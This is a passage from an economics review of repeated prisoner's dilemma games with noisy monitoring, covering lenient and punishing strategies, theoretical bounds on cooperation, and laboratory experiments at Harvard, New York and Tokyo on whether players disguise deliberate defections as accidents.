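Simple alternation earns Ann about 4% more than steady cooperation, compared with 17% more without noise. Bob loses almost two-thirds of his payoff in both cases. Noise therefore does not always favour the exploiter. Here it hides each single defection but also turns some of them into the pairs that Bob punishes.

Tit-for-two-tats fails the deterrence condition when a player's last move came out as C. With δ = 7/8, *g* = 1/3 and one error in eight, a D must lower Ann's future average payoff by at least 0.063 to be deterred. If her last move came out as C, a D lowers it by just 0.018, because Bob will punish it only if an accidental D follows. If her last move came out as D, another D lowers it by more than 0.16, which is more than enough to deter her. A player with a good record therefore has the most to gain from defecting.

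Fudenberg and colleagues found that tit-for-two-tats was not an equilibrium in any of their treatments, because a player could gain by defecting on a clean record. Raising the benefits of cooperation does not make it an equilibrium. Benefits high enough to prevent that defection also lead the player to cooperate after two defections, when the rule calls for punishment, so the threat of punishment is no longer credible.

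Grim2 is lenient too, but its punishment is permanent, and a slip by either player can complete the pair of defections that triggers it. Without noise, a player can safely defect against it in the first round and cooperate from then on. With one error in eight, there is a 23% chance that at least one of two cooperators will slip in the next round, which would end cooperation for good. That risk can deter the first defection. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that, in the treatment with the highest benefits, Grim2 is an equilibrium for error rates between about 3% and 28%, but not without errors. The first step of the argument is therefore false in this case, because noise adds a risk to defecting in the first round.

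Noise also limits extortion. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered "zero-determinant" strategies, which let one player force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs. An extortioner uses such a strategy to stay ahead and to gain more than the partner whenever the partner's payoff rises. Hao, Rong and Zhou (2014), in *Extortion under Uncertainty*, proved that even slight observation noise removes the guarantee of staying ahead. The extortioner can still ensure the larger gain, but the conditions for this become stricter as noise increases.

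### The cost of harsher punishment

One reply to the argument is that Bob can simply punish more. Grim trigger does deter defection at moderate noise, but at great expense. With public signals and ε = 0.1, the 19% chance of a false signal in each round cuts the average payoff of two cooperators to

(1 − δ) / (1 − δ + δ × 0.19) = 0.1 / 0.271 ≈ 0.369

at δ = 0.9. If the deterrent works, nobody defects on purpose, so every one of these punishments falls on players who were cooperating. The punishment is also far heavier than necessary. A bad signal about Ann costs her about 0.33 in future average payoff, nearly seven times the 0.050 that would deter her.

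A pair can recover most of the loss by making punishment unlikely instead of mild. Aoyagi and colleagues note that players do better if a bad signal starts the punishment only with a small probability. Suppose that after any round with a bad signal, Ann and Bob use the same random draw to decide whether to abandon cooperation forever. With their parameters, a probability of about 6% of abandoning it is just enough to deter defection, and the average payoff rises to 0.91. Neither player can profit from this leniency because neither can predict which bad signal will end cooperation.

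The scheme needs public signals and a shared draw so that both players switch together. Two strangers in a laboratory have no way to agree on the 6%, even with public signals, and tit-for-two-tats is much easier to think of.

Another remedy is to judge the whole record instead of the latest signal. Rubinstein's *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses That May Have Been Committed* (1979) considers tax authorities who discover unreported income but cannot tell fraud from forgetfulness. Leniency towards honest mistakes encourages people to cheat deliberately. In a single encounter, the authorities must either punish everyone who underreports, including the forgetful, or punish no one. In a repeated game, they can reserve punishment for offenders whose earlier record is unreasonably bad.

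Let α be the rate at which an honest person offends by accident. Under Rubinstein's rule, the authorities convict a person caught in round *t* + 1 only if the person's rate of offences up to round *t* exceeds

α + √(2*k*α(1 − α) ln ln *t* / *t*), with *k* > 1.

The margin shrinks as the record grows. With α = 10% and *k* just above 1, the authorities tolerate an offence rate of about 15% after 100 rounds and 10.6% after 10,000. Rubinstein proved that under this rule honest people are almost certain to be punished only a finite number of times, and that deliberate offending does not raise anyone's long-run average payoff.

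The margin must shrink gradually. If the authorities always allowed 5 percentage points above the accident rate, people could cheat deliberately in 2.5% of rounds and almost never face punishment, but with no margin at all, honest people would face punishment repeatedly. Even the shrinking margin protects only players who care about the very long run. After ten rounds it still permits an offence rate of about 22%, which leaves room for roughly one deliberate offence on top of the expected accident. Such early gains don't affect the long-run average in Rubinstein's model, but in an experiment where games last about ten rounds, they make up much of what a subject can earn.

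### A program that tries to tell accident from intention

Tsz-Chiu Au and Dana Nau took a more flexible approach to the same problem. Their program, the Derived Belief Strategy, learns how its partner usually behaves and treats departures from that pattern as possible accidents. Au and Nau (2006), in *Accident or Intention*, describe how it works:

1. It starts by assuming that the partner plays tit-for-tat, and then records what the partner does after each of the four possible outcomes of a round.
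2. When the partner has responded to an outcome in the same way several times running, the program adopts this as a firm rule, such as "cooperates after mutual cooperation".
3. When a move breaks a firm rule, the program counts a violation but goes on playing as if the rule still held.
4. If the partner next responds to that outcome as the rule predicts, the program resets the count to zero. If the count passes a threshold, it concludes that the partner has changed and revises its rules.

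Au and Nau entered several versions in the noisy category of a 2005 tournament, in which games lasted 200 rounds and the computer reversed 10% of moves. The threshold had to be fairly high because even unlikely runs of reversals occur in long games. By their calculation, two reversals in a row occur at least once in 84% of such games, three in a row in 16% and four in a row in about 2%. Their most successful version used a threshold of four. The programs had less information than Fudenberg and colleagues' subjects. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) explains that neither program was told even that its own move had been reversed, so the two could have different records of the same round.

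The best version of Au and Nau's program finished third of 165 entries, with an average of 408 points. The two programs above it each had a team of "slave" programs that sacrificed their own scores to help them. Tit-for-two-tats came 30th and tit-for-tat 33rd, both with about 388 points. Against entries outside these teams, Au and Nau's program achieved mutual cooperation in 54% of rounds, about as often as tit-for-two-tats (55%) and more often than tit-for-tat (33%). It cooperated while its opponent defected in only 15% of rounds, compared with 20% for each of the other two. It could tolerate accidental defections as readily as tit-for-two-tats and still stop cooperating with partners that persistently defected.

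Au and Nau acknowledge, however, that a "hypocrite" who usually plays tit-for-tat but occasionally defects without provocation could still exploit the program, which cannot distinguish such defections from noise. If the hypocrite spaces the defections out, the count will keep resetting before it reaches the threshold. Bob faces the same difficulty with a partner who defects in 10% of rounds, and a cleverer rule cannot remove it when the moves contain so little evidence.

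### How informative the signals must be

These remedies all use the same noisy signals, which raises the question of how much cooperation any strategy could achieve with them. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, give a general answer. It depends mainly on the ratio

detectability / (1 − δ).

Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the probabilities of the signals, relative to how much those signals vary by chance. For a player who should cooperate but defects, when the signal is wrong with probability ε, it equals

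(1 − 2ε)² / (ε(1 − ε)).

This ratio is about 7.1 at ε = 0.1 and 0.76 at ε = 0.3. Its denominator, 1 − δ, measures impatience, or the chance that the game ends before a punishment can take effect. Offsetting a rise in noise from 0.1 to 0.3 would require raising δ from 0.9 to about 0.989, which would lengthen the average game from 10 rounds to 93.

If the ratio is small enough, no equilibrium can give players much reason to resist a profitable deviation, and they behave almost as they would in a single play. The proof rests on a limit to how strong incentives can be:

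gain from deviating ≤ √(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs).

The variance matters because deterrence requires a player's future payoff to depend on the signals, and the signals depend partly on luck. Sugaya and Wolitzky average all these quantities over the whole game. A pair could punish defection in one round very severely, but this would leave weaker incentives in others. If a proposed equilibrium breaks the limit, a player can follow it until some round and then profit by deviating, which is close to what an opportunistic defector plans to do.

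The limit applies to both public and private signals, and would hold even if a neutral mediator collected all the signals and advised each player what to do. Pooling information can help players coordinate, but it cannot make up for signals that contain too little information in total. Checking more often does not necessarily help either. If two firms inspect their sales daily instead of weekly, less time passes between checks, but a day's sales reveal less than a week's about whether a rival has cheated. In the standard models of such frequent play, the two effects cancel out.

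Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a near-converse for public signals. When the ratio is large enough, players can sustain almost any payoffs that improve on those of a single play. The theorem assumes a separate signal of each player's action and excludes extremely rare signals. A market price doesn't meet the first condition, because it can fall without showing who undercut it. Neither result settles what happens at intermediate ratios.

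The upper limit on cooperation is quite high at the noise levels that experimenters typically use. In a prisoner's dilemma with *g* = *l* = 1 and δ = 0.9, it allows mutual cooperation in up to 99% of rounds at ε = 0.1 and up to 94% at ε = 0.3. Actual players may fall well short of these limits. Noise does not make cooperation impossible in a game like this, so if cooperation collapses, it is more likely because players use strategies that deter defection poorly or fail to coordinate on better ones.

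### Whether players act on the incentive

A player may not defect even when it would pay, because the profit depends on the partner's strategy, which the player does not know. The tournament entry TESTER exploited lenient opponents, but many entries in Axelrod's second tournament retaliated, and TESTER came 46th, according to the documentation for Axelrod, a software library of tournament strategies. Such rankings depend heavily on which strategies compete. In a far larger tournament that Knight and colleagues ran, the best of Axelrod's entries came 16th.

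The gain may also be too small to notice. Fudenberg and colleagues simulated how different strategies would have fared against the mix their subjects used. In the three treatments where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the highest earners were lenient strategies altered to defect in the first round, but the researchers found no significant use of them. The best cooperative strategy that subjects did use earned 5.3% less in one of these treatments, and only 0.9% and 0.2% less in the other two. The altered strategies fall outside the definition of opportunistic defection, but they profit from the same leniency.

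Subjects who suspected such a gain would have had trouble confirming it. A subject who defected once and then saw the partner play D could not tell whether the partner had retaliated or the computer had reversed a C. If the subject saw C instead, it could have come from a lenient partner or from a retaliator whose D was reversed. A few such trials, each with a different partner, would not reveal an advantage of 1%.

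## Accidental moves: the experiment of Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber

In the experiment that Fudenberg and colleagues ran at Harvard in 2009 and 2010, most subjects played games in which the computer sometimes reversed a move, so a deliberate defection could plausibly pass as an accident. The instructions told these subjects that they would never know whether a partner's move was a choice or a reversal, so they did not have to work out this possibility for themselves.

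The 384 subjects took part in 18 sessions of about 90 minutes each. In every round they chose between two options, labelled A and B. Option A (cooperation) cost the player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the treatment, while B (defection) cost nothing and gave nothing. The ratios of benefit to cost were therefore 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 4, which correspond to *g* = *l* = 2, 1, 2/3 and 1/3. Fudenberg and colleagues ran all four ratios with an error rate of 1/8, and ran the highest ratio again with error rates of 1/16 and 0. Thirty units were worth a dollar, and subjects earned $22 on average, including a $10 show-up fee.

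After each round, the supergame continued with probability 7/8. When it ended, each subject moved on to a new partner, and subjects had 8 to 12 partners per session on average. The matching ensured that nobody met the same partner twice, or met anyone whose play they could have influenced through earlier partners, so defecting against one partner could not provoke retaliation from a later one.

### Cooperation with and without errors

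Subjects were still learning in the early supergames, so the figures below come from the last four of each session.

| Ratio | Error rate | Subjects | C in round 1 | C in all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 72 | 54% | 32% | 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 52 | 75% | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 64 | 79% | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 90 | 76% | 59% | 66% | 32% |
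| 4 | 1/16 | 58 | 87% | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | 0 | 48 | 83% | 78% | 42% | 19% |

Leniency is the share of subjects' choices that were C immediately after the partner's first D, when both players had cooperated until then. Forgiveness is the share of choices that were C in the round after a subject played D, counting only subjects who had started out cooperating and had then met a defection. The working paper's text gives leniency at ratio 1.5 as 17%, but its table and web appendix both give 29%. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014) report an average of 28% per subject in *Who cooperates in repeated games*, a companion study of the same subjects, so 29% is almost certainly right.

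Noise makes always defecting the only equilibrium at ratio 1.5. If players saw only intended moves, grim trigger would need a continuation probability of just 2/3. Subjects cooperated much less in this treatment than in the other three with the same error rate. Among those three, a higher ratio made little difference, although the rise from 49% to 61% between ratios 2 and 2.5 comes close to statistical significance.

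The three treatments at ratio 4 isolate the effect of noise. Cooperation was 78% without errors and 82% at an error rate of 1/16, a difference that could easily be chance, but it fell to 59% at an error rate of 1/8. If many subjects had been waiting to defect until a defection could be mistaken for an error, some sign of it should have appeared at 1/16, where partners let a first defection pass 77% of the time, but cooperation there was as high as anywhere in the experiment.

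At an error rate of 1/8, subjects cooperated much less over the whole supergame than in its first round. At ratio 4 the gap was 17 percentage points, compared with 5 points at the two lower error rates. Hidden defection would produce such a decline, but so can accidents and punishment alone. Accidental Ds were frequent, and players who had begun to punish usually continued. Supergames lasted about eight rounds, so they often ended before these players and their partners had returned to cooperation.

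### What subjects wrote about hiding defections

After the games, subjects could describe their strategy in their own words, and about 120 of those who had played with noise did. Fudenberg and colleagues reproduce their answers in the web appendix. Six subjects wrote about passing off a defection as an error. One, at ratio 2, usually played A but would "slip in a few B's", hoping they would look accidental. Another, at ratio 2.5, first played A for two or three rounds because a B after that would seem less deliberate. A third, in the treatment with an error rate of 1/16, played B about every fourth round and then went back to A "so as to blame the previous round" on the computer. If the partner responded with two Bs, this subject played B for the rest of the supergame.

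Around fifteen others described cooperating first and defecting on a cooperative partner later, without mentioning any disguise. One never chose B twice in a row, because that would probably end cooperation for good. Another chose A for the first four rounds to gain the partner's trust and then switched to B.

These answers give a very rough idea of how common the behaviour was. If the subjects who wrote nothing never behaved this way, about 6% of the 336 subjects who played with noise did. If those who answered were typical of the rest, the share was about 17%. The corresponding figures for subjects who deliberately imitated an error are 2% and 5%. Some answers could be read either way. Two of the 14 subjects who described their strategy in the treatment without errors also reported similar late defections, although they could not pass them off as errors.

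### The estimated strategy shares

Answers like these led Fudenberg and colleagues to look for the false cooperator among their twenty strategies. They also included five that open with D and then follow a cooperative rule such as tit-for-tat or Grim3, because other subjects reported defecting first to take advantage of lenient partners. The estimates, added up by type, are as follows (rounding keeps some columns from summing to 100%):

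| Type of strategy | Ratio 1.5, error 1/8 | Ratio 2, error 1/8 | Ratio 2.5, error 1/8 | Ratio 4, error 1/8 | Ratio 4, error 1/16 | Ratio 4, no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative and lenient | 17% | 60% | 58% | 61% | 79% | 40% |
| Cooperative, not lenient | 39% | 22% | 22% | 12% | 9% | 43% |
| Opens with D, then cooperative | 16% | 1% | 5% | 1% | 7% | 8% |
| Alternates D and C | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
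| False cooperator | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Always defects | 27% | 17% | 14% | 21% | 5% | 6% |

The false cooperator's estimated share is never above 2% and never distinguishable from zero, but the method can reliably detect only shares of about 5% or more. The estimate is no higher with noise than without it, although one would expect it to be higher if the strategy relied on noise to hide its defections. Adding four more strategies to the list hardly changed the result.

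At an error rate of 1/16, an estimated 40% of subjects played tit-for-three-tats, which punishes only after three Ds in a row, and another 22% played tit-for-two-tats. These subjects evidently allowed generously for accidents, which left them open to exploitation, but few of their partners exploited them in a way the method could detect.

Most of the written accounts, however, describe one or two isolated Bs in an otherwise cooperative supergame, which the method treats as mistakes by cooperative players. At ratio 4, the estimated mistake rate is about 5% without computer errors and about 9% at both positive error rates. Slipped-in defections would cause such an increase, but so would ordinary confusion, since a game with errors takes players into more situations where they are unsure what to do.

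In a further check, Fudenberg and colleagues allowed for players who forgive at random, cooperating after a fixed share of their partner's defections. Such players made up between 10% and 19% of subjects in the treatments with cooperative equilibria. The researchers did not add players who defect at random on a cooperative partner, as the tournament entry JOSS did, though the same extension could have included them.

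### How much exploitation would have earned

Where cooperation paid well, the scarcity of false cooperators is unsurprising, because the strategy would have done badly. Fudenberg and colleagues do not report its simulated payoff, but they do report the payoff from always defecting, a strategy that differs only in the first round. At ratio 4, always defecting had an expected payoff of 21.0 units per supergame against the mix of strategies that subjects used, while tit-for-two-tats earned 29.7. Even lenient partners tolerate only one or two defections. Cooperating in the first round therefore mainly postpones the partner's punishment by one round, which would bring the false cooperator to roughly 22 units.

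An isolated defection is more promising. At ratio 4, a D that the computer carries out saves the player 2 units. About a third of partners responded to a first D by choosing D. This costs the player 6 units on average, because the partner would otherwise have given 8 and the computer reverses some C and D choices. Allowing for the chance that the supergame ends first, the expected cost of one round of retaliation is about 0.34 × 7/8 × 6 ≈ 1.8 units, slightly less than the gain. At ratios 2 and 2.5, the expected cost is only about 1 unit.

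But retaliation usually lasted longer than that. At ratio 4, a punisher returned to C in the next round only about a third of the time, and at ratio 2 less than a fifth. Longer retaliation would roughly double or triple the cost and make the defection a small loss. However, these rates come partly from supergames with persistent defectors, and partners probably forgave an apparently accidental D sooner. A subject who slipped in a single defection therefore probably gained or lost very little. One who did so at an error rate of 1/16 wrote that it "didn't really affect my earnings considerably".

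Strategies that open with D also profit from leniency, and they allow a more precise comparison because Fudenberg and colleagues simulated three of them directly. At ratio 2, the best of the three plays Grim3 after the opening D. At ratios 2.5 and 4, the best plays tit-for-two-tats after it.

| Ratio | Best strategy opening with D | Best cooperative strategy in use | Shortfall of the cooperative strategy | Difference per supergame |
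|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.54 units | 9.03 units | 5.3% | 1.7 cents |
| 2.5 | 14.87 units | 14.72 units | 0.9% | 0.5 cents |
| 4 | 29.73 units | 29.67 units | 0.2% | 0.2 cents |

Each of these best responses has an estimated share of 1% or less in its own treatment. Strategies that start by defecting were common only when the benefit-to-cost ratio was 1.5, where cooperation was not an equilibrium and always defecting earned the most. Subjects there had good reason to defect first even if their partner recognized the defection as deliberate.

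### Why so few subjects exploited lenient partners

Even at ratio 2, a subject who used the best strategy in every supergame would have earned only about 20 cents more over the whole session. At ratio 4, the gain would have been about 2 cents.

Subjects also missed much larger gains. About a fifth of those at ratio 4 always defected, although tit-for-two-tats would have earned them about 29 cents more per supergame. Many of them had little chance to discover their mistake because they hardly ever saw how a partner would respond to steady cooperation. In the three treatments with noise and cooperative equilibria, between 9% and 16% of subjects defected in more than 85% of their rounds. Other subjects learned from experience, but slowly. After meeting a partner who cooperated in the first round, they opened the next supergame with C 72% of the time, compared with 65% after meeting one who defected.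 People who learn this slowly are unlikely to find a strategy that is better by a fraction of a cent.

Subjects may also have disliked exploiting a partner who was trying to cooperate. Fudenberg and colleagues make the milder suggestion that opening with D does not fit people's intuitions about how to cooperate. The companion study by Dreber and colleagues is relevant to the first explanation because it examines whether subjects cooperated out of concern for others. After the repeated games, most subjects divided $6 between themselves and a stranger who would take part later (a "dictator game"). About 45% gave something, and the average gift was $1.07.

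At ratio 1.5, the subjects who gave something cooperated significantly more than those who gave nothing. At the higher ratios, where cooperation could be profitable, Dreber and colleagues found no significant relationship between giving and either cooperation or leniency. If anything, subjects who kept the whole $6 were slightly less likely to always defect, as one would expect if selfish subjects had realized that cooperation earned more.

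Dreber and colleagues also tested whether a dislike of unequal payoffs could explain the strategies subjects chose. In the standard model they used, players dislike earning more than their partner and dislike earning less much more strongly. Against the actual mix of strategies at ratios 2, 2.5 and 4, this model favours opening with D and then playing tit-for-tat, because a player who does so seldom falls far behind. Subjects hardly used that strategy, so inequality aversion does not explain why they avoided opening with D. A simpler model, in which players value each unit their partner receives at 0.22 of a unit of their own, fits the behaviour at ratio 1.5 fairly well, but at ratio 4 it predicts far more unconditional cooperation than subjects showed.

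Subjects' ratings of their motives partly support this. In the treatments where cooperation could be an equilibrium, 74% to 86% of subjects, depending on the situation they were asked to imagine, rated earning the most points in the long run as a stronger reason to cooperate than not upsetting their partner. But subjects who gave more weight to not upsetting their partner, or to doing what was morally right, cooperated more.

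This is good evidence against the idea that general kindness sustained cooperation, but weaker evidence on whether subjects were reluctant to cheat. Someone may give nothing to a stranger and still feel bad about betraying a partner who has cooperated for six rounds. Dreber and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out preferences of this kind, which depend on what the other person has done or meant to do. Slow learning and tiny gains are enough to explain the lack of exploitation here. Subjects never had the chance to make a large and obvious gain, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have resisted one.

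### A single defection late in a supergame

The clearest case of opportunistic defection is a subject who cooperates for six rounds, then defects once and hopes the partner blames the computer. This experiment provides very little evidence of how often that happened.

Few pairs still have a clean history by the time such a defection would occur. At an error rate of 1/8, the probability that two players who always try to cooperate have seen no D is 45% after three rounds and 15% after seven. At an error rate of 1/16, it is 41% after seven rounds. A player who defects in round 8 has therefore usually seen a D from the partner or produced one by accident, and the defection may be a delayed response.

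Subjects may also have defected late because they expected the supergame to end soon, not because of noise. Fudenberg and colleagues drew the lengths of the supergames in advance, and by chance nearly all of them lasted at least five rounds, although a continuation probability of 7/8 should end about 41% within four. Some subjects noticed, and one wrote that supergames seemed to last between seven and ten rounds on average, so it was best to play B towards the end.

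To see whether this distorted their results, Fudenberg and colleagues tested whether cooperation fell more steeply within supergames as the session went on. They found no sign of this, even among choices made after a round of mutual cooperation. It is therefore unlikely that many subjects learned to defect late during the session, but the test cannot show how many did so from the start, because a constant rate of late defection would not make the decline steeper over time.

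Comparing the treatments also cannot isolate the effect of being able to pass off a deliberate defection as an accident. Raising the error rate from zero to 1/8 makes this possible, but it also causes accidents, triggers mistaken punishments and lowers the value of the relationship. A cleaner comparison would keep the accidents but let players see which defections were intended. *It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2015) makes this comparison and reports more cooperation when partners could see each other's intentions.

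A replication project in economics by Camerer and colleagues (2016) repeated Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment and again found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, in *It's Payback Time*, reanalyzed the original data with a new strategy called Payback, which resembles tit-for-tat but, unlike it, can be part of an equilibrium. Most of the support that the original estimates gave to tit-for-tat went to Payback instead. A strategy's estimated share can thus depend heavily on which similar strategies are included in the estimation.

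Counting defections after clean histories would avoid this problem, and Fudenberg and colleagues' replication data are public. The treatment without errors would show how often people defect on a cooperative partner when they can't pass the defection off as an error. That treatment had only 48 subjects, and the one with an error rate of 1/16 had 58, so a modest difference between the two could go undetected.

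## Noisy private signals: experiments in New York and Tokyo

At Harvard, both players saw every move the computer carried out, so a subject who defected knew what the partner had seen. With private signals, the partner sees either a good or a bad signal, and the defector can only guess which. Experimenters in New York and Tokyo used such signals to study how people cooperate, and their data also bear on whether people defect when the partner cannot be sure what happened.

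### Why private signals are the hardest case

Suppose Ann and Bob are both cooperating, and each mistakenly sees a bad signal 10% of the time, independently of the other. In 81% of rounds both see a good signal, in 18% only one of them sees a bad signal, and in 1% both do. A player who sees a bad signal is therefore usually the only one who does, so the two cannot coordinate when to start or stop punishing.

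Real cartels have tried to avoid this position. Members of the citric acid, lysine and vitamin cartels took great pains to share their sales figures, according to research by Harrington and Skrzypacz that Aoyagi and colleagues cite. Sharing makes private signals public, so all the members know when one of them has grounds for complaint.

Without such sharing, Ann has a reason to act on a bad signal only if she has real doubts about Bob. In one solution, some players always defect, the rest play grim trigger, and nobody knows which kind of partner they have. A bad signal then makes it more likely that Bob always defects, which gives Ann a reason to punish him. In a laboratory that pairs subjects at random, this mixture could describe the actual subjects.

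But Ann's doubts must outweigh the value of the relationship. Aoyagi and colleagues note that at δ = 0.9 a player would rather go on cooperating after a bad signal. Theorists can repair the argument by dividing the supergame into separate games that the players rotate through, which makes the future of each game less valuable, but two strangers in a laboratory are unlikely to think of doing this.

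### The Ely–Välimäki equilibrium

Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki found a simpler solution, in which each player randomizes their response to each signal, with probabilities that leave the partner indifferent between C and D in every round. Bob then doesn't need to work out what Ann has seen, because C and D are equally good for him whatever she has seen. Theorists call this kind of equilibrium "belief-free". Ely and Välimäki (1999) proved that if players are patient and their signals are accurate enough, such strategies can support any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what they could secure alone.

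In the simplest version, Bob looks only at the latest signal. He cooperates with probability *r*(c) after a good signal and *r*(d) after a bad one. His responsiveness is the difference, *r*(c) − *r*(d), which equals 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a player who ignores signals.

If Ann plays D instead of C, with *g* = *l*, the consequences are:

1. She gains *g* in the current round.
2. The chance that Bob sees a bad signal rises by 1 − 2ε.
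3. A bad signal lowers the chance that he cooperates in the next round by *r*(c) − *r*(d).
4. If he plays D instead of C in that round, she loses 1 + *g*.
5. The next round takes place only with probability δ.

Her D has no further effect, because Bob's later moves depend only on later signals. She is therefore indifferent when

*g* = δ(1 − 2ε)(1 + *g*)[*r*(c) − *r*(d)],

which gives

*r*(c) − *r*(d) = *g* / [δ(1 − 2ε)(1 + *g*)].

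Ann does best to cooperate in every round if Bob is more responsive than this, and to defect in every round if he is less responsive. Noise raises this threshold because it makes a bad signal depend less on what she does.

With the payoffs and continuation probability used in New York, the formula gives 0.292 without noise and 0.365 when 10% of signals are wrong. At that error rate, Bob could cooperate after every good signal and after 63.5% of bad ones. If both players did this, they would average 1 − ε*g*/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.96 per round, compared with 0.37 for two grim-trigger players with public signals.

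The formula fixes only the difference between the two probabilities. Cooperating after 80% of good signals and 43.5% of bad ones would also be an equilibrium, even though players would defect after 20% of good signals. These defections would not be opportunistic, because nobody would gain by them. The theory therefore predicts how strongly players respond to signals, but not how often they defect without provocation.

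Several theorists doubt that real players would settle on such an equilibrium. Ann is indifferent, so she has no reason to randomize at exactly the rate that keeps Bob indifferent. Heller's *Instability of belief-free equilibria* shows that these equilibria do not survive small changes in how potential opponents behave, and that essentially none of them is evolutionarily stable. They also depend on the exact value of δ. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 lowers the required responsiveness from 0.365 to 0.346, so a player whose partner stays at 0.365 then has a strict reason to cooperate. *Blackwell equilibria in repeated games* considers only strategies that remain optimal for all sufficiently high values of δ. With independent private signals, only defection in every round meets that requirement in the prisoner's dilemma.

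The prisoner's dilemma is also unusually favourable to belief-free strategies. Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004) found in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* that these strategies cannot support the full range of payoffs in most other games, even as the noise vanishes.

### The New York experiment

Aoyagi and colleagues ran twelve sessions at New York University with 206 subjects: 66 under perfect monitoring, 68 under public monitoring and 72 under private monitoring. The continuation probability was 0.9, and the signals in the two noisy treatments were wrong 10% of the time.

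A subject who chose C received 46 points after a good signal and 8 after a bad one. A subject who chose D received 54 or 16, which was 8 points more after either signal, or 6 cents in most sessions. Under perfect monitoring, subjects saw what their partner had actually chosen, but a lottery with the same odds determined their points. If both cooperated, each had a 90% chance of getting 46 points and otherwise got 8. The three treatments therefore had the same expected payoffs and risk. The researchers also used the same sequences of supergame lengths in all three.

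After each supergame, subjects saw the complete history of both players' choices and signals, so good signals could conceal a partner's defection only until the supergame ended.

| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| C in round 1 | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| C in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| C after own C and a good signal | 94.6% | 92.2% | 92.1% |
| C after own C and a bad signal | 41.4% | 55.3% | 46.9% |
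| C after own D and a good signal | 22.3% | 47.0% | 35.1% |
| C after own D and a bad signal | 11.4% | 13.5% | 10.5% |

The first two rows cover the last four supergames of each session. All these figures come from the 2015 working paper. The abstract of Aoyagi and colleagues' 2019 published article keeps the conclusion that noise makes strategies more complex and more lenient, but omits the working paper's comparison of how forgiving they are.

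Private noise did not reduce cooperation, despite the theoretical difficulties. Cooperation was higher with public noise than with perfect monitoring, by a statistically reliable margin. Aoyagi and colleagues point out that this result does not hold generally, since an earlier experiment by two of them found less cooperation when public signals became noisier. Overall cooperation rates are also a poor measure of hidden defection, because extra leniency could raise them while hidden defection lowered them.

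The row for a player's own C and a good signal is more relevant to the question. The difference between the treatments in that row could easily be chance, but it would matter if it were real, because a player who defected an extra 2.5% of the time at each of nine opportunities would do so at least once in about a fifth of ten-round supergames.

Even if the difference is real, it could have other causes. With public monitoring, a subject who cooperated and saw a good signal about the partner sometimes saw a bad signal about themselves. Partners responded to such a signal with D about 45% of the time, so some of the subjects' defections may have been pre-emptive. If subjects defected 5.4% of the time when both signals were good, as they did under perfect monitoring, they would have had to defect after about 29% of bad signals about themselves to produce the overall rate of 7.8%, which is quite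 plausible.

With private monitoring, subjects could not see the signals about themselves and had less reason to trust a good signal about their partner. Since 61% of subjects cooperated in round 1, about 7% of the good signals in that round came from a partner who had defected. Under perfect monitoring, subjects saw what their partner had actually done. A cautious subject might therefore defect slightly more often in the private treatment without intending to exploit anyone.

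The estimated share of false cooperators was zero in all three treatments.

Subjects also coordinated better than the theory of private monitoring would suggest. Both players chose the same action in 66% of rounds under private monitoring, compared with 72% under perfect and 71% under public monitoring. The rate under private monitoring was about 12 percentage points higher than it would have been if the two players had chosen independently.

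In Dvorak and Fehrler's *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty* (2024), communication before play produced very high cooperation at the start of a supergame, and under perfect monitoring this was enough to keep cooperation high. An earlier version of the study reports that communication raised efficiency under all three kinds of monitoring.

### What a hidden defection earned in New York

Aoyagi and colleagues found that subjects responded more strongly to exact signals than to noisy ones. Responsiveness was 0.354 under perfect monitoring, 0.249 under public monitoring and 0.295 under private monitoring. Subjects who followed the simple Ely–Välimäki equilibrium in every treatment would have responded more strongly to the noisy signals. The result depends a good deal on the sample, however. In round 2 alone, responsiveness was lowest under perfect monitoring.

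Taken at face value, these figures mean that defection paid slightly in both noisy treatments. But they average over all histories, including those where the partner was already defecting and had little cooperation left to withdraw. An opportunist would want to know how a partner who had just cooperated would respond. The conditional rates above give a rough answer:

| | Perfect | Public | Private |
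|---|---|---|---|
| Required responsiveness | 0.292 | 0.365 | 0.365 |
| Observed over all histories | 0.354 | 0.249 | 0.295 |
| Observed when the partner had just played C | 0.532 | 0.369 | 0.452 |
| Expected loss from one D against such a partner | 14.6 points | 8.1 points | 9.9 points |

The immediate gain was 8 points, so one hidden defection roughly broke even under public monitoring and lost about 2 points under private monitoring, before counting any retaliation beyond the next round. The calculation may overstate the loss for a player with a clean record, because some of the partners who saw a bad signal had already seen others. Still, New York subjects had no obvious profit from defecting on a cooperative partner, so it isn't surprising that few did.

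Subjects who gave credit for good behaviour were the most open to exploitation. Under private monitoring, an estimated 20% of subjects followed a strategy called Sum2, in which the player keeps a running score between −2 and 2. The score starts at 0, rises by one with each good signal and falls by one with each bad one. The player cooperates unless the score is negative, so a partner whose first two signals are good can then produce two bad ones without being punished.

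When 10% of signals are wrong, a player gains little by building up a good record against Sum2 and then defecting. In a long game, a player who always cooperates averages 1.00 per round. One who defects at random in 15% of rounds averages 1.03, and one who defects in 25% of rounds averages 1.00 again. Because the signals are private, the player cannot see the score and so cannot tell when another defection is safe.

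### The Tokyo experiment

Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2019), in *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, tested what happens when the signals become much less accurate. All 224 participants, students at the University of Tokyo, played with private signals, which were correct 90% of the time for half of them and 70% of the time for the other half. The version published in 2020 under the same title has the same conclusions.

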